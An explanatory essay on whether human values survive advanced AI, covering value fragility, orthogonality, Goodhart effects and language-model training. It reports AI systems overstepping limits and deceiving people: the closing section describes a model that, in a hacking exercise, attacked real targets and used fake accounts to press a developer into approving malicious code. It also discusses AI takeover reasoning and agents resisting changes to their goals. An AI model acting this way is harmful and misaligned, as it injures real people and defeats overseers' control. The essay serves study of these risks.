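# Whether Human Values Survive a Transition to Specialised or General Machine Intelligence

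## What survival of human values would mean

Human values, in this report, are the things people want for their own sake, both now and after careful thought. People disagree about what those things are. Human values would survive if the world still contained what people care about in the long run, even after machines came to do most of the work and make most of the decisions. Whether that will happen is a question partly for ethics and partly for research on artificial intelligence (AI).

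What survival would mean depends on which future one has in mind. Eight cases cover most of the range: a single general machine with almost the right values; language models that learn from human writing; an open market of specialised machine minds; a policy of building specialised tools and no general agents; institutions that no longer need people; a few AI models that advise billions; a future divided among many value systems; and a deliberate handover to AI. Some are thought experiments or proposals, and others describe systems already in use.

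### Terminal and instrumental value

People want many things as a means to something else, and the usual way to identify these is to keep asking why. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives the example of someone who agrees that it is good to help others in need. Asked why, they answer that it is good for people to have what they need. Asked why that is good, they might say that it pleases those people. Eventually they can only reply that the thing is good in itself. That final thing has terminal value (philosophers also write "intrinsic" or "final"), and the things that lead to it have instrumental value.

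The distinction matters because losing an instrumental good does no harm if something else serves the same purpose. If people want paid work only for the income, a world that supplies the income another way has lost nothing. But it has lost something if they want the work itself, or the standing it gives them among their neighbours.

The philosopher William Frankena's list of terminal goods, one of the longest, includes life, consciousness, happiness, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, just distribution, freedom, achievement, adventure and good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it omits wilderness and animal species, which some people also value for their own sake. Hedonists would reduce the list to pleasure. These disagreements affect which futures count as good. A hedonist could judge a galaxy of contented machines a success even if it contained no knowledge,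 love or beauty. G. E. Moore thought it absurd to rank a world with only pleasure above one with slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love and beauty.

People also cannot simply write their values down. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) describes a shopper who weighs a product's price, safety, beauty and sustainability. The shopper cannot say whether sustainability is three times as important as safety or one and a half times, and also relies on criteria that never come to mind. Anyone who wants to pass human values on to a machine has to pass on these unstated criteria too.

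### Values on reflection

People also make mistakes about what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B, although he asked for box A. An agent's values on reflection, which extend this idea to ethics, are those it would endorse after thinking long and well with full information.

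Working out what a person would want on reflection is harder in cases less simple than the boxes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky does not count the killing among the things Fred wants on reflection, but admits that Fred would need some persuading. He calls the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the person as he is today "distance". He also describes "spread", where the outcome of reflection is unpredictable, and "muddle", where the person's wishes contradict one another.

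Our remote future selves may want things we cannot understand, so Yudkowsky would be far more willing to let them veto an action than command one. If they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, he thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it might be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

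Acquiring full information might also change a person, and the definition does not settle whether the later self has gained insight or gone astray. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two cases. Someone may discover what she wanted all along, in which case there was a fixed target she did not know about. Or her values may change through drift, choice or some transforming experience, in which case there was no fixed target for a machine to find.

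### Three senses of survival

With these terms in hand, "human values survive" can mean any of the following:

- **Humans still decide.** People hold the power to settle what happens, whatever they then choose.
- **The content carries over.** Whoever decides, human or machine, cares about what people care about.
- **Values change by processes people would endorse.** The values of the future may differ from today's, but argument, experience and free choice brought them there.

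Each of the three can hold when the other two fail. For example, a ruling family that uses obedient machines as police could, over three generations, condition everyone, including its own children, to care only about the size of its monuments. Humans would still make the decisions, but friendship and curiosity would be gone, and nobody would have endorsed how they were lost.

If a machine seized power with a faithful copy of the values people hold today, it could protect love, knowledge and justice while consulting nobody and permanently forbidding any revision of those values. The content of human values would survive, but people would decide nothing and their values could no longer grow.

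A hypothetical society illustrates the last sense. It debates for a thousand years, keeping every question open and every step reversible. Early on, it votes to let machines govern, and its descendants come to value things that no one alive today would recognise as worth having. The process was sound throughout, but humans no longer decide and the original values have disappeared. Reasonable people disagree about whether human values have survived in this case or gradually died out.

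Whether people would endorse a change in their values depends on how far they took part willingly and could have turned back. Few would object if a woman gave up meat after years of argument with her friends, when she could have dropped the matter at any point. A gambler whom an app has taught to crave the next spin had less say in the change and less chance to reverse it. Many real cases fall between these two. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, starts from the premise that human values are malleable and that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, an essay series on the same argument, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A manipulative machine would cause illegitimate changes. The benevolent despot above prevents legitimate ones, which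 is an extreme form of value lock-in, the fixing of one set of values so that later generations cannot revise it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) finds a milder risk of the same kind when developers align AI to values that do not adapt.

### Why intelligence does not settle the matter

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent has for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom therefore argues against relying on greater intelligence to bring better goals. If it did, most of the worry would disappear, because a sufficiently clever machine would work out what is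 good and then do it.

Bostrom's argument defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This skill can serve any goal, though Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with objective moral facts. Someone might object that a superb intelligence would grasp moral truths and be moved by them to act. David Hume's view that belief without desire never moves anyone would answer this objection, but Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. An agent might feel the pull of a moral belief and have a stronger opposing desire. It might also lack whatever faculty a full grasp of moral facts requires and still plan superbly. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined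 a man indifferent to any suffering that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, even for Tuesdays, given what he cares about.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what is likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it modestly, as the claim that great capability does not guarantee any particular final goal. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a machine a goal of one's choosing. Nor does it make machines unpredictable, since one can still reason about their behaviour from what the designers intended and managed to build, from a human template if the machine copies one, or from the means that nearly any goal requires.

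One of those means is keeping the goal itself. An agent that wants paperclips will get more of them if it still wants paperclips next year, so it has a reason to resist changes to its final goals. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. This contrast complicates the third sense of survival, since human values have always changed and a machine might have reason to prevent its own from changing.

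Heylighen rejects Bostrom's thesis for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They learn from human writing and, in his view, take in human values along with human knowledge. He adds that an intelligence without such values could not tell what is relevant and would be overwhelmed by possibilities. The first point concerns which goals real systems acquire, which the thesis leaves open. The second, if correct, would be a stronger objection, because it denies that a system can be intelligent without human values. But a system may need a sense of what matters to people in order to understand them and still not share their concerns, as is true of confidence tricksters.

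### Specialised AI, general AI and agents

Specialised AI, also called narrow AI, is built for a bounded task. A chess program is specialised even if it beats every human player. General AI can do most intellectual tasks that a person can. An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing its own actions over many steps, whereas a more passive system supplies information and leaves its user to act.

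Generality, skill and independence are therefore separate properties. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that a system can have autonomy, generality and intelligence in any combination, and proposes that developers avoid combining high levels of all three. He also distinguishes two kinds of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend, or what is good. An obedient system does what its user wants, so people still make the decisions. A sovereign system acts mainly on its own goals, in the broad interest of humanity. The content of human values must have carried over to such a system, because nobody is in a position to overrule it.

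In late 2026 the leading systems are general models that work as agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail three-quarters of the hardest coding tasks in the set. OpenAI and Anthropic also both sell systems that work as teams, in which a lead agent creates subagents, assigns them parts of a job and assembles the results. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (Vals AI, 2026) tested two models on programming at two levels of effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons. Ethan Mollick had expected that people would need to design such teams carefully, but concedes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that the models have learned to organise themselves.

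Specialised and general machine intelligence can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a company can give one general model a hundred narrow jobs, which makes it look like a hundred specialised models.

### Fragility, diversity and control

Three considerations bear on every one of the eight cases, and each can support hope or alarm.

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimised hard for slightly altered human values would be worth little when judged by the original ones. For example, a planner who wants the highest average happiness and one who wants the greatest total would agree about curing malaria. But if each could design a civilisation from nothing, the first might choose a few ecstatic people and the second immense numbers of barely contented ones. The effects of small differences in values grow with the power and single-mindedness of whoever acts on them. If the fragility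 claim is false, or if nobody optimises that hard, a rough copy of human values could preserve most of what matters.

A diversity of agents or cultures might protect human values better than a single one would. Several powers can check each other, an error in one need not be an error in all, and one culture may preserve a value that another neglects. But if every agent's values are slightly wrong, adding more agents does not correct them, and rivals under pressure may abandon values that do not help them compete. A hundred agents that run on the same model may also share the same faults. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that benign quirks in single agents might compound into bad collective results.

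Control covers who steers and whether they can correct course. It is valuable mainly because it lowers the standard everything else has to meet, since people who can notice a mistake and undo it do not need to get their values right the first time. But the result still depends on who has control. The ruling family with its monuments had excellent control, and people with the power to correct errors can also forbid anyone else from correcting them. Control can also lapse without a struggle if those who stop to ask where things are going lose out to competitors.

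## A single general intelligence with almost the right values

Suppose one general AI becomes powerful enough to decide the future by itself, and its values match human values in nearly every respect. Nobody can overrule it, so whatever people care about survives only if its values include it. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a machine with 99% of the right values could produce a future worth almost nothing, rather than one about 99% as good as the best one.

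### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is steered by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.

The thesis goes further than two claims that often accompany it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a clever machine could have almost any goal. *Complexity of value* is the claim that the goals we would want a machine to have are complicated, so any simple goal someone proposes is almost certainly wrong. A person could accept both and still expect a rough copy of human values to produce a good future, which Yudkowsky denies. He thinks human value has many dimensions, and that losing even one of certain dimensions would ruin everything, while losing others would do less damage.

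He illustrates this with three imagined minds. One has almost all of human morality but no boredom, so it finds the best experience available and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that the feelings should be about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, without having done any of these things.

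The remaining mind has the opposite fault. It makes real discoveries but does not value subjective experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is less sure of this example because he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

Even a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) would have to use its own values to judge whether it was wasting the universe. If it didn't feel boredom, it would see nothing wrong with the billionth replay and would have no reason to give itself a dislike of repetition.

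A better objection is that every successful mind needs something like boredom, because any agent that starts out ignorant has to divide its time between exploring new options and exploiting the best one it has found. A visitor who spends a month in a strange town does well to try several restaurants, but trying new ones becomes less useful as the month runs out, and an efficient diner settles on the best one so far. Yudkowsky expects most possible agents that maximise a fixed score to explore as much as is useful and then repeat themselves. Humans want novelty even after exploration has stopped being useful. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* explains this desire as one of evolution's instrumental policies that became a terminal value, much as people enjoy sex even when they use birth control. Evolved aliens might or might not have acquired the same trait.

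This is a good answer to the claim that boredom is universal. It does not show that a machine built by humans would lack boredom, because that depends on how they build it.

Yudkowsky also responds to cosmopolitans, who think it bigoted to insist on human values and would gladly leave the galaxy to minds with interests of their own. He says he too would welcome strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and pursue aims he could never understand, but he thinks such a civilisation would exist only if human values had been successfully passed on. Cosmopolitans picture aliens who are conscious, enjoy their lives, learn, choose freely and do not repeat one moment forever. Those are human criteria, so familiar that cosmopolitans forget to list them. Without them, Yudkowsky expects a universe filled with paperclips or something equally dull. Even improving on human morality requires a standard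 of improvement, which he thinks exists only in human brains.

The reply succeeds against anyone who claims to have no preference about what replaces us, but is weaker against someone who expects other minds to share part of the list. Animals that evolved separately from us might still feel something like pleasure and curiosity, and many people would rank a civilisation of such animals well above paperclips.

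Yudkowsky admits that the essay mostly states its conclusion, and that a full defence would draw on about three-quarters of what he had written on his blog. The three minds show that some omissions would be terrible, but not that small errors in general would be.

### Extremal Goodhart

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), looked for a formal argument that would cover small errors in general. The closest he found comes from work on Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

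*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways this can happen, two of which are relevant here. In regressional Goodhart, a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. For example, the sweetest apple in a basket is probably good but may not be the best. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. Someone who looks for the sweetest substance a chemist can make will end up with something that is not food. The change can be sudden, and good results within the ordinary range give little warning of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that language models can show the same fault with the length of their answers.

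Carlsmith applies the idea to values, arguing that the true values and slightly wrong ones mostly agree about familiar options but diverge in the vastly larger space a superintelligence searches. We then cannot infer anything about an outcome's true value from its top score on the wrong values, so we should expect it to be as valuable as a random arrangement of matter. Most people would find a random arrangement worthless, so they should expect the outcome the machine ranks highest to be worthless too.

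The weak step in the argument is the claim that the correlation between the proxy and the goal breaks down completely. Carlsmith says someone needs to explain when and why this happens, and several mathematical papers give partial answers. They treat the proxy as the goal plus or minus an error, and examine what happens to the goal when only outcomes with very high proxy scores are selected.

The answer depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of cases at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. Enormous errors are therefore so rare that a very high score more often comes from a moderate error and a moderate amount of real value.

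If errors instead follow a power law, enormous ones are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. When the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, the goal and the proxy become negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime, in which further optimisation makes things worse. In the weak regime, it merely stops helping. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case with no Goodhart effect, where the goal rises to its maximum along with the proxy.

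Extremal Goodhart can therefore affect a proxy but does not always do so. Nobody has measured the tails of the difference between human values and a machine's copy of them. The models also treat this difference as random, but a mind that lacks boredom makes the same mistake every time.

### The further premises

Carlsmith defines value fragility broadly, so that it covers any two agents whose values on reflection differ slightly, not only humanity and a machine. He separates it from the claim, which he calls extremely non-convergent reflection, that two agents who start with slightly different desires and convictions will still differ at least somewhat after reflecting. If that claim is false and a wide range of starting points leads to the same considered values, a machine with slightly wrong desires might reason its way to the right ones, even if value is fragile. If reflection does leave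 people with different values but value is not fragile, they could be happy in one another's ideal worlds. You should expect to dislike almost anyone else's ideal future only if both claims are true.

Carlsmith guesses that small variations on a single person would often converge. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about machines because, as he puts it, reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at bad goals. An agent can learn that a belief is false when its predictions fail, but it gets no such signal when goals that looked fine in training go wrong elsewhere.

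Value fragility also matters in practice only if real agents optimise to extremes. The paperclip maximiser does so by design, because it values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, cares equally about all of the future, and judges actions only by their results. Carlsmith doubts that every sophisticated agent will become like it. An AI might get 99% of what it wants from a tiny share of the available resources, or it might refuse certain actions whatever their results. Some researchers are also trying to design powerful systems that do not optimise so hard.

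He suspects that paperclips are a misleading example for another reason. They are nothing like human values, so even a mild effort to make them produces little that people want. An assistant with a slightly skewed idea of honesty is a fairer test of "almost right". It would act much like an honest assistant in ordinary conversations, and it is unclear how hard it would have to pursue its idea of honesty before the difference became serious.

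Carlsmith thinks value fragility bears mainly on what an AI would do after seizing power, although people often use it to argue that an AI would seize power in the first place. If takeover is very easy and there are many ways to do it, an AI that expects to get 99% of what it wants from a world run by humans might still take over for the last 1%. The same reasoning applies to an AI with exactly the right long-term goals. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that such an AI would probably take over too, although people would like the result. Humans would then no longer make the decisions, even though their values would survive.

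Fragility can affect an AI's decision to take over when the attempt is difficult and might fail, because the AI then has to consider how bad the alternative would be. If humans kept control and optimised hard for human values, the result might be as worthless to the AI as a future full of paperclips would be to us, which would make a risky attempt more attractive. An AI that was easy to satisfy, or that trusted people to give it a share of the future, would have less reason to take the risk.

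### Humans with slightly different values

The Goodhart argument sets no minimum on how much values must differ to cause harm. Carlsmith therefore applies it to people, with uncomfortable results.

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in a machine that supplied blissful illusions. If Yudkowsky's examples are right, a future built on their ideals would be worthless. Carlsmith also dislikes such machines, but thinks a universe full of bliss would be far better than one full of paperclips. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an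 empty one. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about the exact definition of perfect pleasure.

Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that moral systems agree about ordinary cases because people designed them all to fit the same intuitions about theft, charity and so on. The systems have little in common when taken to their limits. In Alexander's caricature, utilitarians fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

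A strict believer in fragility would have to distrust even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love could change their values slightly. Carlsmith calls this "an even deeper atheism", because someone who held it would have faith in no power except themselves at this moment. Neither he nor Yudkowsky holds the view, but Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky's premises lead towards it unless something else is added. That gives some support to the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that the case against AI also applies to our own descendants.

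One possible addition to the argument is that humans would converge on reflection, which Carlsmith calls a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from each other. In an appendix to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he accepts that this is a real difference between the cases. But relying on it weakens the original argument, because it means accepting that the size of the error matters. A machine with almost the right values may then not be disastrous, even if a very different one would be.

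Carlsmith also points out that we do not currently rely on our neighbours sharing our values. Laws, rival powers and shared norms prevent anyone from optimising the whole world, so we do not have to find out what a neighbour would do with that power. A single general intelligence is frightening partly because it removes those limits.

### A worked example

A small example shows how different errors behave. Suppose a world has only two goods, such as discovery and friendship, and 100 units of resources to divide between them. If x units go to discovery and y to friendship, let the true value of the world be √(xy). The best division is 50 units each, which gives a value of 50. Because the formula multiplies the two goods, a world with no friendship has a value of zero however many discoveries it contains.

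Now put different machines in charge, each of which maximises its own approximation to the true value.

| What the machine maximises | Units of x and y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| √(xy), the true value | 50 and 50 | 50 |
| x + 0.9y | 100 and 0 | 0 |
| √x + 0.9√y | about 55 and 45 | 49.7 |
| √x + 0.5√y | 80 and 20 | 40 |
| √x + 0.1√y | about 99 and 1 | 9.9 |
| √x, with y left out | 100 and 0 | 0 |

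A machine that maximises x + 0.9y undervalues y by only a tenth, but it converts all of y into x, because it always values a unit of x at 1 and a unit of y at 0.9, however little y is left. Raising the weight on y to 0.999 would not prevent this.

The machine that maximises √x + 0.9√y undervalues y by the same tenth and loses less than 1% of the value. It has diminishing returns: each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. It therefore stops favouring x when another unit of either good would add the same amount, at 1/(2√x) = 0.9/(2√y), or y = 0.81x. Even a machine that gives y half the proper weight keeps about 95% of the value. But diminishing returns don't protect a good that the machine has left out altogether, because the machine gains nothing by adding that good, however much x it already has.

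The result also depends on how the true values combine. If x and y could replace each other, so that the true value was x + y, every machine in the table would score a perfect 100. When Yudkowsky claims that a single loss can ruin the future, he is in effect claiming that some human goods multiply, or at least that nothing else makes up for their absence.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove more general results about omission. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and a robot's goal includes only some of those attributes. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible level, because if one were any higher, the robot could still sacrifice a little of it to gain more of something the goal includes.

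The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how low that attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the condition under which this harm can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the person's total utility stays above a fixed level. Omitting any attribute will then eventually do unlimited harm, provided that attribute can fall far enough. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but tell the system to optimise only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with any other pair. Total utility in this example is the sum of the four goods, so omission can be ruinous even when goods do not multiply.

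Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) makes a related point about diminishing returns. He imagines a robot that is unsure which of two squares it should occupy. If returns are constant, it goes to the slightly more probable square and stays there forever, but if each visit is worth slightly less than the last, it keeps returning to both. Armstrong thinks we fear Goodhart effects partly because we know that our own values have diminishing returns, so twice as much friendship does not make up for a world without fun. He would worry much less about a machine that took this into account and weighed many possible goals, as long as they included the right one. He says that making sure the right goal is included, which is again the problem of omission, is probably the most important problem in the area.

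### Where the thesis holds

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a machine that gives no weight to something essential and pursues everything else without limit. His three minds fit this description, since each lacks one thing completely. Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, objects that these are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. She says one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose.

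The answer therefore depends on which mistakes people make when they give a machine its values. Someone who writes the values down will probably leave things out, as Heylighen's shopper would if asked to list every reason for a purchase. A system that learns from examples may be more likely to include everything but get the proportions wrong. In the small world above, wrong proportions would be a much less serious mistake than an omission, provided the machine also learned that returns diminish.

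Yudkowsky has claimed elsewhere that the value of an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness would fall rapidly if you began to mutate it. That may be true of computer code, where changing one character can delete a whole requirement. But that would not mean value falls as fast when a machine cares a little too much about discovery and too little about friendship.

The same distinction applies to people. Two people who both want liberty and equality, but weigh them differently, could probably live well in each other's ideal worlds if both thought that each value has diminishing returns. But a negative utilitarian gives no weight to happiness, and a complete egoist gives none to anyone else. I expect these omissions to be as dangerous in a human dictator as in a machine.

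A machine with the wrong goals could also give some weight to ours. Carlsmith calls this niceness and thinks it could remove much of the fragility, but the amount matters. Suppose the machine in the example has x as its own goal but also gives some weight to the true value, √(xy). It scores 22.4 if that weight is half the weight it gives x, and 5 if it is a tenth.

The loss of value also depends on how hard the machine optimises. Suppose the machine that maximises x + 0.9y starts from an even division, which scores 95 out of a possible 100 by its own measure. If it goes on to 99, it holds 90 units of x and 10 of y, and the true value has fallen from 50 to 30. Gaining the last point reduces the true value to zero. A machine that stopped at 99% of its maximum score would leave most of the true value intact.

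Greater wealth does not necessarily bring the outcome closer to the best possible one. Consider a machine that maximises x + 10√y, which has diminishing returns for y but not for x. It buys 25 units of y and spends everything else on x. With 100 units to spend, it achieves 87% of the best possible value. With 10,000 units it achieves 10%, and with a million only 1%. The world still improves in absolute terms, from a score of 43 to about 5,000. Whether this is a disaster depends on whether one compares the future with the present or with the best that was possible. Value fragility looks much more plausible on the second comparison.

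All of these machines act alone, and nobody corrects them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, a person who can revise a robot's goal at regular intervals gains from its work, even though each version of the goal is incomplete. Carlsmith likewise wants developers to build corrigible AIs, which follow instructions and accept correction, rather than AIs that people would trust to optimise the universe.

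He expects corrigible AIs to tolerate more errors in their values. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options, rather than searching for the most honest action imaginable, so a slightly odd concept of honesty is good enough if it sorts actions correctly. Similarly, a program with a strange concept of a cat may still recognise most photographs of cats, although its idea of the most catlike image possible might look nothing like a cat.

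A corrigible AI could still go wrong. If it pursues a long-term goal but is forbidden to lie, it may look for a way to seize power without lying. Carlsmith thinks relying on machines that are smarter than people and have motives nobody understands is extremely dangerous. But while there is an argument that slightly wrong goals would usually lead to catastrophe, he has yet to see a comparable one for slightly wrong rules about accepting correction.

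## Language models trained on human text and preferences

Today's language models learned from an enormous number of examples rather than from a written list of human values, so they are a partial test of whether a machine can pick up what people care about without anyone stating it explicitly. The test is partial because people still supervise these models and can switch them off.

### How values get in

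In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast collection of human writing. To predict how a letter of condolence continues, or what the neighbours will say about a broken promise, a model has to learn a good deal about what people value. The collection also contains propaganda and fraudulent emails, and the model learns to continue those too.

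Post-training then narrows the model to one character, a helpful assistant. Developers usually begin with example conversations for the model to imitate. Next they show people, or another model, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. If answers A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), which is 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Because the reward model is fitted to the judges' choices and not their reasons, a flattering answer can score as highly as an honest one.

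Some developers also train models using principles they have written. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and compares answers according to these principles, and the results become training material. The principles can be short and needn't define words such as "honest" and "harm", because the model has already learned what they mean from human writing.

### Barnett's argument

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem of specifying values with a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A person in a wheelchair wants to get their mother out of a burning building, and has a device called an Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device can't take instructions in English, so the user asks for a large distance between the mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from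 a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition leaves out something else the user cares about, such as her health, her state of mind or the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

An instruction can fail because it does not capture what the speaker wants, or because the listener does not want to follow it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected both problems to be hard for AI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett takes this as evidence that the first problem, capturing what the speaker wants, is easier than MIRI had suggested.

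Barnett claims that GPT-4 both understood human values and gave its judgements openly. If a machine understood human values perfectly but lied about them or stayed silent, its knowledge would be useless to anyone trying to specify a goal. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to one of GPT-4's successors, ask how good that outcome would be, and use the answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgement.

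Much of the essay is about what MIRI used to believe. Barnett quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they matched people at everything else, which would be too late to help specify values. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has said that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee such language ability so early.

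Barnett does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the problem of specifying them is completely solved. The weak point in his argument is the word "adequate", because an ordinary person's judgement works well on ordinary cases, but extremal Goodhart could apply if a machine searched for the outcome that scored highest on it. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and that Yudkowsky's parable asked only for the judgements the user would make. That is a fair reading of the parable, but it does not show that an ordinary person's judgement is a safe target for a superintelligence.

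### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky answers that many readers have misunderstood the parable. He says he always expected a superintelligence to know everything relevant about human preferences, and that if asked in 2007, he would have said it could "obviously" predict what people would say about a relative in a burning building. He chose the Outcome Pump, which has no beliefs at all, to illustrate how much information a system's preferences need before it can safely be given great power. The amount might be tens of thousands of bits (he uses 13,333 as an example), but for his purposes anything between a hundred and a billion would raise the same problem.

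A model needs only beliefs to predict how people would answer a moral question, just as a novelist can write a saint's dialogue without being a saint. Yudkowsky therefore does not think good answers show that what the model knows about human values has reached its preferences. He thinks getting it there is hard, but for reasons separate from his parable. He says the parable is consistent with people doing it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

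Some readers replied to Yudkowsky that current models do more than predict. They argued that a model trained to follow instructions also carries them out, and that a system that acts by writing text is acting helpfully when it gives a helpful answer. They acknowledged exceptions; a model might, for example, write a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme.

Another commenter thought the order of events mattered more. Models came to understand human values before they had dangerous abilities. The old fear was that a machine would need those abilities before it could understand human values, leaving no time to make it care about them. Developers can now use a model's understanding as a target for training, but a model could meet that target because it cares, because it is deceiving its trainers, or because it follows the pattern without caring about the result.

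Barnett seems right that specifying values for ordinary cases turned out easier than MIRI's writings suggested. Heylighen's shopper could not list all her reasons for a purchase, yet a language model can usually guess what she would choose. If the danger was that people would leave something out, learning from examples has reduced it. Yudkowsky's question of whether a model cares about human values is still open. Testing models on more moral questions with obvious answers will not settle it, because a model that cares and one that only knows what to say would both pass.

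A model that cares about other people should avoid harming them even if that means failing at its task. It should keep doing so when it thinks nobody is watching, when other agents behave badly, and after its developers train it on something unrelated. A model that merely knows what people value could give the right answer when asked and then ignore it when it acts.

### When answers and actions come apart

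Researchers have found such a gap in Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave it a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

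AISI then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though these were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

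This is strong evidence that a model can identify an action as harmful and still take it. It does not show that strangers' interests have no weight in the model's decisions. A driver who texts at the wheel would also say, if asked, that texting endangers pedestrians. The driver may care about them too little or fail to think of them while driving. Similarly, the researchers' direct question may have brought up a consideration that the model did not raise while working. The distinction makes no difference to the developer under attack, but it matters for forecasts, because a value with too little weight may still limit the damage as a system grows more powerful, while a missing value will not.

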